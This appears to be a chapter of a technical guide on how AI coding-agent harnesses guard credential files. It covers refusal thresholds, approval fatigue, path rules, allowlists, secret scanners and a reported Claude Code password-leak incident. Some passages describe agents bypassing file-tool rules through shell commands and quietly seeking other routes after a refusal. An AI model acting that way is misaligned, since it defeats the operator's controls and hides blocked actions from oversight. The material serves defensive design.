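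The agent can have access to the README and `.env.example`, but it should not have access to the production kubeconfig or the SSH key. For the test cluster, the harness can let kubectl use the kubeconfig but redact the private key if the agent opens the file directly. The harness might still require confirmation before the agent deletes that cluster, because the low label describes the damage to the shop, not whether the operator wanted the cluster deleted.

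### When to refuse

Often the harness can't be sure that a file is sensitive. Let p be the probability that it is, L the loss if the agent exposes a sensitive file, and C the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pL, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Refusing is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(L + C) > C, so the harness should refuse when

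p > C / (C + L)

Suppose exposure costs $10,000 and a wrong refusal costs $10 of someone's time. The harness should refuse when the probability that a file is sensitive exceeds 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%. It should therefore refuse even if 998 of every 1,000 similar files are harmless.

This result depends heavily on L, which people rarely know. The threshold rises to 9% if L is $100 and falls to 0.001% if L is $1 million. L also depends on what happens after the read, and is much higher if the agent posts its output publicly.

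The formula assigns no cost to a correct refusal, but an agent may need a sensitive file to do its job. If every refusal costs C, the threshold becomes C/L. That makes almost no difference when L is a thousand times C, but with L at $20 and C at $10, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

A refusal prevents loss only if the agent cannot get around it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and 77 involved a shell command that bypassed the rules on the file tools. If half of all refusals fail in this way, a refusal prevents on average only half the expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

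The most doubtful assumption is that users will tolerate the refusals. Suppose the agent requests 1,000 files, each with a 0.2% chance of being sensitive. Refusing them all saves an expected $20,000 and costs $9,980, so it is worthwhile under the formula. But the user sees about 998 wrong refusals for every two correct ones and may well turn the control off. Zhong and colleagues describe this happening with sandboxes. When a sandbox blocks a command, some harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox.

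If one wrong refusal in 1,000 leads the user to switch off protection worth $50,000, each wrong refusal costs another $50 on average. Adding this to C raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Anthropic faced a similar choice with auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. In the version Anthropic first described, a fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With the illustrative costs above, the fast filter alone would be cheaper if more than about one action in 1,300 were dangerous. Anthropic used both stages. It measured misses on only 52 real cases, so neither miss rate is precise. C may also be well below $10 here, because after a wrong block the agent receives the reason and usually needs just one retry to find another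 approach.

### Asking, and approval fatigue

Asking the user seems like a good compromise between allowing and refusing. If a question costs $1 of attention and the user always answers correctly, then with the same L and C, asking is the cheapest response whenever p is between 0.01% and 90%, which covers nearly every doubtful file.

Users don't answer approval requests well. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after seeing many of them. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. A better test of carelessness is whether users notice a dangerous request.

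Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline within sessions is harder to explain that way.

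If users catch 13.6% of sensitive files, asking has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 0.07% and 0.10%. If they catch 5%, asking never has the lowest expected loss, because allowing is better for files that are probably harmless and refusing is better for the rest. These limits are only illustrative, since the catch rates come from dangerous commands and the losses are invented. Still, they show that asking is valuable only if people read the question.

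Developers' own accounts are more favourable, but not reassuring. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A deny rule would enforce that preference even when the user approves requests without reading them.

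However, many people prefer to decide case by case. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assignment, such as reading private messages. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while a group that was asked about every action saw 18. But the group with rules stopped only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the other group.

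Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more careful. The experiment doesn't show why, and Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group with rules. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulation to reach the compatible conclusion that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. How quickly people tire is an assumption in the simulation, so it can't confirm the size of the effect.

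Users can also stop the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

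The content of the approval prompt also matters. Zhong and colleagues describe a prompt to approve an ordinary build command in a project with a malicious dependency. The build would read the user's SSH key, but the prompt doesn't show this, so even an attentive user would probably approve it. People seem to engage more with a description of the whole job. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

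A label can make an approval request more informative. Joshi recommends that the request show the harness's own warning before the model's description, because the model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. A warning that the command uses the production kubeconfig, which lets anyone who holds it shut down the shop, gives the operator a reason to stop that may not be clear from the command itself. Joshi also advises against one-tap approval for flagged requests, and would let operators deny a request from a notification on a locked phone but not approve it.

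## Classifying files by location and name

The labels on the shop's eight files depended on knowing what each file gives access to. A harness usually has only the path in the tool call, so the most common way to classify a file is to compare its path with a list of patterns. This is quick and doesn't require opening the file. It fails when the harness interprets the path incorrectly or when the path doesn't indicate enough about the contents.

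### From a path to a match

Most lists use *glob* patterns, in which `*` stands for any run of characters, so `*.pem` matches `server.pem`. Many tools also accept `**` to match folders at any depth, so `~/.kube/**` covers everything inside `.kube`.

Suppose a harness must refuse whatever matches `~/.kube/**`. The operator's account is `dana`, and the agent is working in `/home/dana/shop/frontend` when it asks to read `../../.kube/config`. That text doesn't match the pattern, although it leads to a file the pattern should cover. The harness therefore has to put both into a standard form before comparing them:

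1. Expand the home directory. The `~` is shorthand, not a real folder name, so the pattern becomes `/home/dana/.kube/**`.
2. Resolve relative parts and links. Each `..` means the parent folder, so the request becomes `/home/dana/.kube/config`. If any part of the path is a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another path, the harness replaces it with its target.
3. Normalise case where the file system ignores it. On a Mac with default settings, `.KUBE` and `.kube` are the same folder. On most Linux systems they are two different ones.
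4. Compare the result with each pattern. Here it matches, and the harness refuses the read.

The harness has to resolve links and `..` together, from left to right. If `docs` is a link to `/srv/docs`, then `docs/../notes` means `/srv/notes`. A harness that first deletes `docs/..` as redundant will check a different file from the one the operating system opens. Resolving links doesn't reveal a *hard link*, a second name for the same stored file, because neither name points to the other.

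Docker's *Ignoring files* documents a harness in which users list paths in a file called `.agentsignore`. The file tools resolve links and relative parts before matching, so spelling a path differently makes no difference. Docker also derives permission rules from the same list, but these compare the text exactly as the model wrote it, and Docker warns that an alternative spelling can get past them.

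Before the harness can classify a file by location or name, it has to find the path in the tool call. Joshi notes that a path can arrive under an unexpected argument name, inside another argument, or as a file URL. He recommends one shared check for every tool that takes a path, and a test that covers every tool in the harness's register, so that a new tool can't go unchecked because its developer forgot to add the check.

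### What a real list covers

OpenJarvis' *Security*, part of the agent framework's documentation, lists all 16 default patterns for sensitive files. Each pattern describes a filename, not a folder. The last column below adds a sensitive file that the patterns in that row don't match.

| Patterns | Intended target | A similar file they miss |
|---|---|---|
| `.env`, `.env.*`, `*.env` | Environment files | `.envrc` |
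| `.secret`, `*.secrets` | Generic secret files | `secrets.yaml` |
| `credentials.*` | Credential files | `~/.aws/credentials` |
| `*.pem`, `*.key` | Certificates and private keys | `server.key.bak` |
| `*.p12`, `*.pfx`, `*.jks` | Key bundles and Java keystores | `release.keystore` |
| `id_rsa`, `id_ed25519` | SSH private keys | `id_ecdsa` |
| `.htpasswd`, `.pgpass`, `.netrc` | Password files for web servers, databases and network logins | `.git-credentials` |

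The pattern `credentials.*` misses the AWS file because it requires a dot after the word. The list also has no pattern for `~/.kube/config` or `.npmrc`. A filename pattern for the kubeconfig would have to match every file called `config`, including Git's settings file in each repository, so the kubeconfig is better suited to a rule about its folder.

According to OpenJarvis' *file_policy*, the check uses Python's `fnmatch` function when a faster version in another language is unavailable. `fnmatch` ignores case on Windows but not on a Mac, so a developer who relies on it has to handle step 3 separately. The published wrapper function also doesn't expand `~` or resolve links, so other code has to do both.

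OpenJarvis applies the list in its file-reading tool and when it adds files to the agent's memory. Users can't switch off the check within the file-reading tool. The documentation advises anyone who needs unrestricted access to configure the agent without that tool. That means giving up the whole tool even when the only blocked file a user needs is a harmless `.env.example`.

Another product, agentjail, blocks access to whole folders, including `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and all of `~/.config`, as well as files named exactly `credentials`. Blocking all of `~/.config` protects the GitHub login in `~/.config/gh`, but also blocks the harmless settings of every other program that uses the folder. agentjail also blocks the desktop and downloads folders, where people often leave customer exports, but its list of folders omits `~/.kube`.

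*Default Configuration*, the reference page for another file guard, lists the rule for SSH keys as off by default. A team that hasn't read the page may wrongly assume that installing the guard protects its SSH keys.

Most of these lists classify a file only as sensitive or not, so a test password gets the same treatment as a production key. grith's *Sensitive path heuristic* instead assigns scores, with separate values for reading and writing. Reading from a credential directory such as `.kube` scores 4.0, and writing to it or deleting from it scores 4.5. The higher score for writing suits a kubeconfig because a malicious entry in one can run a program.

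### Secrets by place and secrets by name

Unlike filename rules, folder rules rely on where programs store their credentials. For example, kubectl uses `~/.kube/config`, and people rarely keep anything else in such folders. A rule for one of these folders seldom blocks ordinary work by mistake, but it doesn't protect a credential that someone has moved elsewhere.

Other files can be identified as secret by their names. Developers conventionally put passwords in `.env` and private keys in files ending in `.key`, and these files can appear in any project. A rule based on the name works in any folder, but it can also match unrelated files. Apple's Keynote, for example, saves presentations with the extension `.key`. Even a correct match can cause problems, since the project may need its `.env` to run.

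Joshi describes a change to his own harness, Crewroom, that ignored this difference. The change hid credential files by name as well as by location, and it passed a security review that measured only what it blocked. A later check of ordinary tasks found that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the environment file at the top of its own repository. In a second working copy of a repository, the harness blocked a package-registry settings file that the project tracked as normal source. In projects stored under a hidden or synchronised folder, agents could not read environment files at all.

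He now recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change and comparing the harness's decisions with its earlier ones. This is easy for path rules, because the same path should always produce the same decision.

### Joshi's card on hiding credentials

Joshi's paper presents each design decision on a "card" that lists the options, an *invariant* (a condition that should always hold), cases that break the invariant, and a test. Card P4 covers credentials and gives three options for what a harness should hide.

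A harness can hide one list of files everywhere, which gives strong protection but breaks projects, or leave the list to the user, which is flexible but gives little protection. A third option is to hide the fixed locations where login credentials are stored in every mode, never reopen them, and apply name rules only where they already work without disrupting projects. This is the most reasonable default for a coding agent because it is strict where that disrupts projects least, although some secrets that name rules could catch remain readable.

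The card lets the builder decide how to handle a project's own secret files, such as `.env`, and requires only that the builder state whether the agent can read them.

A kubeconfig has a fixed location but is hard to protect because kubectl reads it on every call. Hiding it from every process would stop the agent from investigating the frontend. For such files, the card suggests hiding only the credential, or leaving the whole file readable and preventing changes to it. Leaving it readable keeps kubectl working but gives the agent the production token. A later option is to let the agent use a credential it cannot read.

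The invariant, which is narrower than the options, is that fixed login locations must be hidden from commands and from every file tool inside the harness, for both reads and writes, in every mode. Joshi marks it "Open", which in his scheme means unresolved, or found false in his harness and not yet fixed. Separate tests of the path-taking tools, the filename variants and a dummy home directory had passed, but the invariant failed when he assessed Crewroom as a whole.

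That result is one author's assessment of his own private harness, using his own checklist and scoring rule, with no second rater. He used scripted replies instead of a real model. For the security items he published only the verdict, so readers can't tell which place was exposed or through which tool. He also says that in his notes P4 scores better under a narrower reading of the checklist. In this one harness, passing tests of individual rules didn't guarantee that the harness as a whole would pass, but the result doesn't show how often other harnesses fail.

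### Twelve items and two lists

A small constructed test shows where path rules fail. The short list has three patterns for places (`~/.ssh/**`, `~/.aws/**` and `~/.kube/**`) and five for names (`.env`, `.env.*`, `credentials.*`, `*.pem` and `*.key`). The table compares this list with the OpenJarvis patterns, applying all four matching steps to both. "Missed" means the agent can read a sensitive item, and "false alarm" means the harness refuses a harmless one.

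| Item | What it holds | Short list | OpenJarvis patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Private key | Refused | Refused |
| `~/.ssh/id_ed25519.pub` | Matching public key, harmless | False alarm | Allowed |
| `~/.kube/config` | Cluster credentials | Refused | Missed |
| `~/clusters/shop.yaml` | Production kubeconfig, listed in `KUBECONFIG` | Missed | Missed |
| `~/shop/.env` | Application passwords | Refused | Refused |
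| `~/shop/.env.example` | Placeholders, harmless | False alarm | False alarm |
| `~/shop/src/credentials.py` | Code for a login form, harmless | False alarm | False alarm |
| `~/shop/server.key.bak` | Backup of a private key | Missed | Missed |
| `~/shop/deploy/login` | Link to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Refused | Refused |
| `~/shop/src/checkout.py` | Ordinary source code, harmless | Allowed | Allowed |
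| `~/.gitconfig` | Name and preferences for Git, harmless | Allowed | Allowed |
| Variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Access token that is in no file | Missed | Missed |

The short list makes six errors, missing three of the seven sensitive items and refusing three of the five harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of refused items that are sensitive, is 4/7, or 57%. Its *recall*, the share of sensitive items that it refuses, is also 4/7. The OpenJarvis patterns also make six errors, but they miss four sensitive items and refuse two harmless ones, for a precision of 60% and a recall of 43%. The items were chosen to be hard to classify, so these rates don't predict results on an ordinary project, where most files are source code that neither list would match.

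Several of the correct answers depend on normalisation. If the harness did not resolve links, both lists would miss `deploy/login`. If it also did not expand `~`, the three place patterns would match nothing, and the short list would refuse only one sensitive item, `.env`.

Some of the errors are easy to fix. *Default Configuration* makes exceptions for `.env.example`, `.env.sample` and public SSH keys, and Docker's format lets users restore a file by putting `!` before its name. An exception for `.env.example` is safe only if nobody has pasted a real password into the file. To catch backups, Joshi suggests testing at least 50 variants of sensitive names, including endings such as `.bak` and `~` and the words that file managers add to copies. This wouldn't help with a kubeconfig copied to `notes.txt`, because a secret in an innocuously named file can be found only by checking the file's contents.

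A renamed kubeconfig such as `~/clusters/shop.yaml` has nothing distinctive in its name or location, but kubectl finds it because the `KUBECONFIG` environment variable lists it. A harness can read that variable at startup and protect every file it lists, along with the key and token files those kubeconfigs refer to. This method finds kubeconfigs by kubectl's own rule instead of guessing from names, but it misses any that a user specifies only in a particular command.

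File rules cannot protect a secret in an environment variable such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but a harness can apply name patterns to environment variables. Card P4 recommends removing variables with secret-like names from the environment of every command, and always removing the agent's own login. A command that needs a token must then receive it through explicit approval. Name patterns can still miss secrets, such as a password in a variable called `DATABASE_URL`.

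### Refusing by exception or by default

Both lists in the test are *denylists*, which permit everything except what they name. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued for *allowlists*, which permit only what they name. Their principle of "fail-safe defaults" is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, in a passage that Levchenko reproduces in *Principles* (2017), a university lecture on computer security.

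They argue that the designers of a large system will overlook some objects. If the designers forget to permit something, a legitimate user soon runs into the refusal, but if they forget to exclude something, nobody may notice because the system works as usual. The false alarms and misses in the table differ in the same way. A developer will probably discover that the agent can't read `.env.example` during the first task that needs it, while `server.key.bak` could stay readable for years.

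Saltzer and Schroeder expected someone to notice a wrong refusal quickly, but an agent may look for another route and never mention the refusal. A harness with an allowlist should therefore show its refusals to the operator.

Refusing access is also not always safe. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets insiders leave in an emergency. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that the usual reading of the principle, which is to deny access, may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. An agent repairing a production outage could face a similar problem if its allowlist omitted a log it needed. In most programming work, though, a refused read only delays the agent.

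Allowlists for agents already exist. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys* (2026) describes OpenShell, in which an administrator lists the paths an agent can read or write. The operating system blocks every other path, so the administrator doesn't have to know where each program keeps its passwords.

Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, compared the two approaches by trying to read ten credential files. One was in an invented folder called `custom_vault`, which represented an unforeseen location. A sandbox modelled on those in current coding agents blocked `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.gnupg`, but left four of the ten files readable, including `.npmrc` and `.git-credentials`. Zhao's own system blocked all ten. On Linux, it gives the agent an apparently empty home directory, then restores selected folders that compilers need.

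Two details weaken the comparison. The simpler sandbox reportedly blocked folders containing only three of the ten files, yet it stopped six reads, so its description is probably incomplete. On macOS, Zhao's system uses a denylist for reads that explicitly names `custom_vault`, so only the Linux result tests an unforeseen location. Even on Linux, credentials stored outside home directories may need separate rules.

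### What each list costs in ordinary work

A denylist is easier to introduce because it blocks only the files that match its patterns. But someone then has to maintain it, adding a rule for each new tool that stores a login and an exception for each harmless file whose name matches a pattern.

An allowlist takes more work to set up, because programs read many files that their users never think about. Joshi warns that denying access by default can break name lookup, databases and connections to container software. He also notes that hiding Git's global configuration can make every Git command fail.

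A harness that asks the user about every action its allowlist doesn't cover can interrupt them often. Zhao applied several sets of rules to 28,087 tool calls recorded in 52 real sessions. One set allowed edits inside the project and familiar single commands, and required approval for most other actions. It would have interrupted the user on 28.5% of calls, compared with 53.3% for asking about every change. A major reason for the interruptions was that 39% of the shell commands combined several operations or contained inline code, which a harness can't safely approve using a list of simple commands. The sessions came from one organisation, and the rules covered commands as well as files, so a list of readable folders alone could cause far fewer interruptions.

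An allowlist that permits only `~/shop` makes five errors on the twelve items. It correctly blocks `~/clusters/shop.yaml`, which both denylists missed, but it wrongly blocks `~/.gitconfig` and the public key. It protects nothing inside the project, so `.env` and `server.key.bak` are readable, and it leaves the token in the environment exposed.

It makes sense to use both an allowlist and a denylist. The allowlist limits the agent to the project and the few outside files that its tools need. The denylist then blocks sensitive files within that area, where a strict allowlist would be impractical because the agent constantly creates and opens new files. If the lists disagree about a file, access should be refused.

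Adding the short denylist to the project-only allowlist leaves two misses, the key backup and the environment token, but produces four false alarms. Permitting `~/.gitconfig` and `.env.example` reduces the false alarms to two. The combination then has one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm than the short denylist alone. If an exposure is a thousand times as harmful as a wrong refusal, as in the earlier example, avoiding the miss matters far more than avoiding the false alarm.

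Zhao combines the lists differently on macOS, with an allowlist for writes and a denylist for reads. An agent needs to write in only a few places, but compilers and package managers there read from so many system folders that it is difficult to list them all. With this setup, the agent can read any sensitive file missing from the denylist, and both lists can only be as precise as the sandbox's rules allow.

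Neither arrangement can reliably classify `src/credentials.py`, because the file could contain a login form today and a production password after the next edit, without its path changing.

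## Classifying files by content

A harness has to read `src/credentials.py` to tell whether it holds a login form or a production password. *Secret scanners* search text for strings that are likely to be credentials. Developers already run scanners such as Gitleaks and TruffleHog on code before they publish it. A scanner can find a private key in `server.key.bak` or a kubeconfig renamed `notes.txt`, which path rules tend to miss. It also reports where the secret is, so a harness can redact that value and pass on the rest of the file. Names and addresses lack the recognizable formats that scanners look for, so finding personal data requires other methods.

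### Formats, entropy and key names

The most reliable sign that a file contains a credential is a string in a format that only one provider uses. Stripe's secret keys for live payments begin with `sk_live`, for example, and GitLab's personal access tokens begin with `glpat-`. A scanner stores each format as a pattern that specifies which characters can appear where. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) used TruffleHog to search about ten million websites for exposed keys. TruffleHog recognises over 800 types of secret, some of which have two parts, such as an AWS key ID and its matching secret key.

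Many credentials have no fixed format, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is *Shannon entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i, and the sum covers each different character once. The result is in bits per character. In the word `password`, six letters appear once, with a share of 1/8 each, and `s` appears twice, with a share of 1/4:

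H = 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (1/4 × 2) = 2.75 bits

The made-up token `k7Qz2mXv9RtB4wLp` has 16 different characters, each with a share of 1/16:

H = 16 × (1/16 × 4) = 4 bits

A threshold of 3.5 bits separates these two, but other strings are harder to separate:

| String | What it is | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `password` | Ordinary word | 2.75 |
| `Summer2026!` | Password a person might choose | 3.10 |
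| `checkout.py` | Filename | 3.28 |
| `k7Qz2mXv9RtB4wLp` | Random token | 4.00 |
| `abcdefghijklmnop` | Start of the alphabet | 4.00 |

The formula doesn't depend on the order of the characters, so the alphabet scores as high as the random token. A string of n characters also can't score more than log₂ n bits, so even a random eight-character password gets at most 3 bits.

A classifier can use a nearby name to detect a secret that has neither a known format nor high entropy. In a kubeconfig, the value after `token:` or `client-key-data:` is probably a credential, as is the value after `DB_PASSWORD=` in an `.env` file. But the value may also be a placeholder or a reference to a variable that holds the real password.

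### Trying the credential

A scanner can check a suspected credential by trying to log in with it. For an AWS key, TruffleHog calls a function that returns only the identifier of the account the key belongs to, and the key works if the call succeeds.

Demir and colleagues ran this kind of check for 14 services. TruffleHog had found about two million candidates, and only 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Most of the failures came from the pattern for GitHub tokens, which matches any 40 hexadecimal characters, a form that websites also use for session and tracking identifiers. It produced 1.9 million candidates, of which 119 worked. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, whose pattern was also too broad, 21% of candidates worked. For Telegram, whose tokens have a distinctive structure, 85% did.

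The narrower patterns work better than these shares suggest. According to Demir and colleagues, the rejected candidates for Stripe, OpenAI, AWS and SendGrid were well-formed keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced, so the scanner had correctly recognised them as keys.

Live verification authenticates with the credential, which is a use in the sense defined earlier, so an agent harness should have the owner's agreement in advance. It also requires a suitable test for each service. The researchers could check only 14 services, but the websites contained 557 types of credential. A password for a database on a private network may be impossible to test from the developer's machine. A harness therefore shouldn't release a file just because a login failed. Verification is more useful after an exposure, for deciding which credentials to rotate first.

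### Passwords saved with approved commands

Suppose an agent runs a command that logs in to the shop's database with the password `Summer2026!`. No provider issued the password, so it doesn't match any provider's format. Its entropy is lower than that of the filename `checkout.py`, so any threshold low enough to flag the password would also flag ordinary filenames.

The text around a value only sometimes shows whether it is a password. `PGPASSWORD=` clearly introduces a password for the PostgreSQL database. MySQL's database client accepts a password after `-p`, but in `mkdir -p` the same option creates missing folders. A scanner needs rules for each command to distinguish these uses.

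In November 2026, the application security company Apiiro reported finding many passwords in public that Claude Code had saved in allow rules. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. Some rules are patterns, such as one that allows every command starting with `npm test`. Others contain the exact command. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) explains that the file stores these commands character for character, including any passwords in them.

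Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that Claude Code caused it, not the model. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved full commands this way by default.

The settings file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer, so Claude Code adds it to the developer's personal list of files for Git to ignore. But that list isn't copied with the project. According to Apiiro's report, which Cybernews quotes, the protection fails if someone copies the project to another machine, turns an existing folder into a repository later, or has already committed the file.

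Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. It found at least one real secret in 1,122 of the files (1.1%), and 1,379 different secrets in total. According to iTnews, these included 379 database passwords, 122 administrative keys for the database service Supabase, 43 SSH logins and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One file contained the owner password for the database of a medical-records app.

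A wider search also covered older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts. It brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

Apiiro counted a string as a real secret if an AI reviewer accepted it and it either had a known provider format or was a password next to a public server address (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live.

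GitGuardian published a separate count a few days later, which Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) summarises. The count covered everything pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files their owners had since removed. GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 (17%) worked when it detected them. New leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian does not know why they fell.

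### What Gitleaks and TruffleHog caught

Apiiro also ran two common scanners on the 1,122 files. It reported a count for each scanner and the number of files that both missed. Subtraction then gives the overlap.

| Result | Files | Share of Apiiro's finds |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks flagged the file | 564 | 50.3% |
| TruffleHog flagged the file | 643 | 57.3% |
| Both flagged it | 300 | 26.7% |
| At least one flagged it | 907 | 80.8% |
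| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19.2% |

The scanners often caught different files, so running both is worthwhile. If their misses were unrelated, about 238 files would be expected to get past both scanners, which is close to the actual 215.

The percentages only approximate recall, the share of all files containing secrets that a scanner finds, because Apiiro's method missed some of those files. For example, its definition leaves out a password for a server with no public address. If 500 more files contained secrets that neither Apiiro nor the scanners recognised, Gitleaks' detection rate would be 35%, not 50%. The percentages could also be too low. If 100 of the 215 files that both scanners missed held only harmless strings that the AI reviewer had wrongly accepted as secrets, the combined rate would rise from 81% to 89%.

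Counting by file also hides some misses, because a scanner that finds one key in a file gets full credit even if it misses four passwords there. The published figures omit how many of the other 103,063 files the scanners flagged, so nobody can calculate their precision from this study.

A rule based on the filename would have caught all of these files. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends rejecting any upload that adds a file with this name, then scanning other uploads for known token formats. By Apiiro's count, only 1.1% of the files the name rule stopped would contain a secret, but this hardly matters because a personal settings file has no reason to be in a shared repository. The rule does not check changes to copies a project already tracks, so a team has to remove those first.

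### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that "Historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing" and that many good tools exist for it. He said his team was looking into prevention and would try out basic secret scanning and ways for auto mode to catch such commands. He also advised developers to use auto mode instead of permission rules. Cherny answered "Yeah good catch" when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

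Basic scanning would help, but a scanner that performed as Gitleaks or TruffleHog did on Apiiro's files would still miss 43% to 50% of them. Apiiro recommends two habits that don't depend on detection. Users can put the secret in an environment variable and refer to it by name in the command, or they can approve a pattern instead of the exact command. A pattern keeps the password out of the file but also permits commands the user has never seen, so the environment variable is better where the program supports it.

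Cherny also argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it. But GitGuardian checked about 3,000 of the leaks and found every secret inside a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, which is evidence that people did not create the files by hand. As for who committed them, Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored a commit that changed the file, though a person may have asked for those commits.

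Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, according to iTnews. In April 2026, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* described a scan by the security company Lakera, which found the settings file in 428 npm packages. Of those files, 33 contained credentials, or about one in 13.

### Tokens with no recognisable format

Credentials also turn up in the configuration files that list the MCP servers a harness connects to. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes a September 2026 study in which Hush Security analysed about 82,000 of these files from public GitHub repositories. In 12% of the places where a credential belongs, the file contained the credential itself. The other places held a reference to an environment variable or secret manager, a prompt for the user, a placeholder or nothing.

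A scanner that relied on provider formats alone would have missed 55% of the hardcoded secrets, because they had no format that identified a vendor. These included opaque bearer tokens for internal MCP servers, which made up 31% of all the hardcoded secrets.

Hush recognised the others by their key names, length, entropy and mix of characters. This is easier in a configuration file than in a shell command, because the value sits in a labelled field. Hush's own analysis found that hardly any of these values were harmless identifiers, but Hush did not try to log in with them. Like Apiiro's rates, the 55% is a share of only the secrets that the method could recognise, so the count could have missed short passwords chosen by people.

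A recognisable format also helps set the sensitivity label. If a scanner identifies a token's type, the harness can look up what tokens of that type usually permit. Hush judged that 24% of the hardcoded credentials were of types that have broad access and never expire by design. An opaque token's format doesn't show its type, so the token's owner has to specify what it opens.

### Why most alarms can be false

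Even a scanner that rarely flags harmless files can produce mostly false alarms when secrets are rare. Suppose a computer has 100,000 files, 200 of which contain secrets, and a scanner flags 80% of the files with secrets and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 160 files correctly and 998 wrongly, so about 86% of its alerts would be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with secrets | 160 | 40 | 200 |
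| Harmless files | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

Precision is 160/1,158, or about 14%, so roughly six of every seven alarms are false. Even if the scanner found all 200 files, precision would rise only to 17%. To reach 50% precision at the original recall, the scanner would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.16%.

Precision improves much more if the scanner searches where secrets are common. In Apiiro's data, one in ten settings files larger than 8 KB held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The imaginary scanner's precision would be about 90% on the large files and at most 14% on the small ones. Location and name are therefore sensible criteria for choosing which files to scan closely.

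Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the harness does with a flagged file. With the weights given earlier to each kind of error, it should refuse a file when the chance that the file is sensitive exceeds 0.1%. Before the scan, every file has a 0.2% chance, so the harness would have to refuse them all. After the scan, the chance is 14% for a flagged file and 0.04% for an unflagged one, so the harness can allow the unflagged files, which are nearly 99% of the total. Asking the user about each flagged file instead of refusing it could mean 1,158 questions, most of them about files that aren't sensitive, which is enough to cause approval fatigue.

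### The model as a classifier

A language model can use clues that patterns miss. It may recognize that `-p` introduces a password in a MySQL command, and that `src/credentials.py` only draws a login form. It could also review a scanner's alarms, as Apiiro's AI reviewer did. If a reviewer kept 95% of the true finds in the example and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, precision would rise from 14% to 60%. Recall would fall from 80% to 76%, and the reviewer could not recover the 40 files that the scanner never flagged. The 95% and 90% rates are invented, and Apiiro's study gives no way to estimate real ones because nobody tested the credentials that its reviewer accepted.

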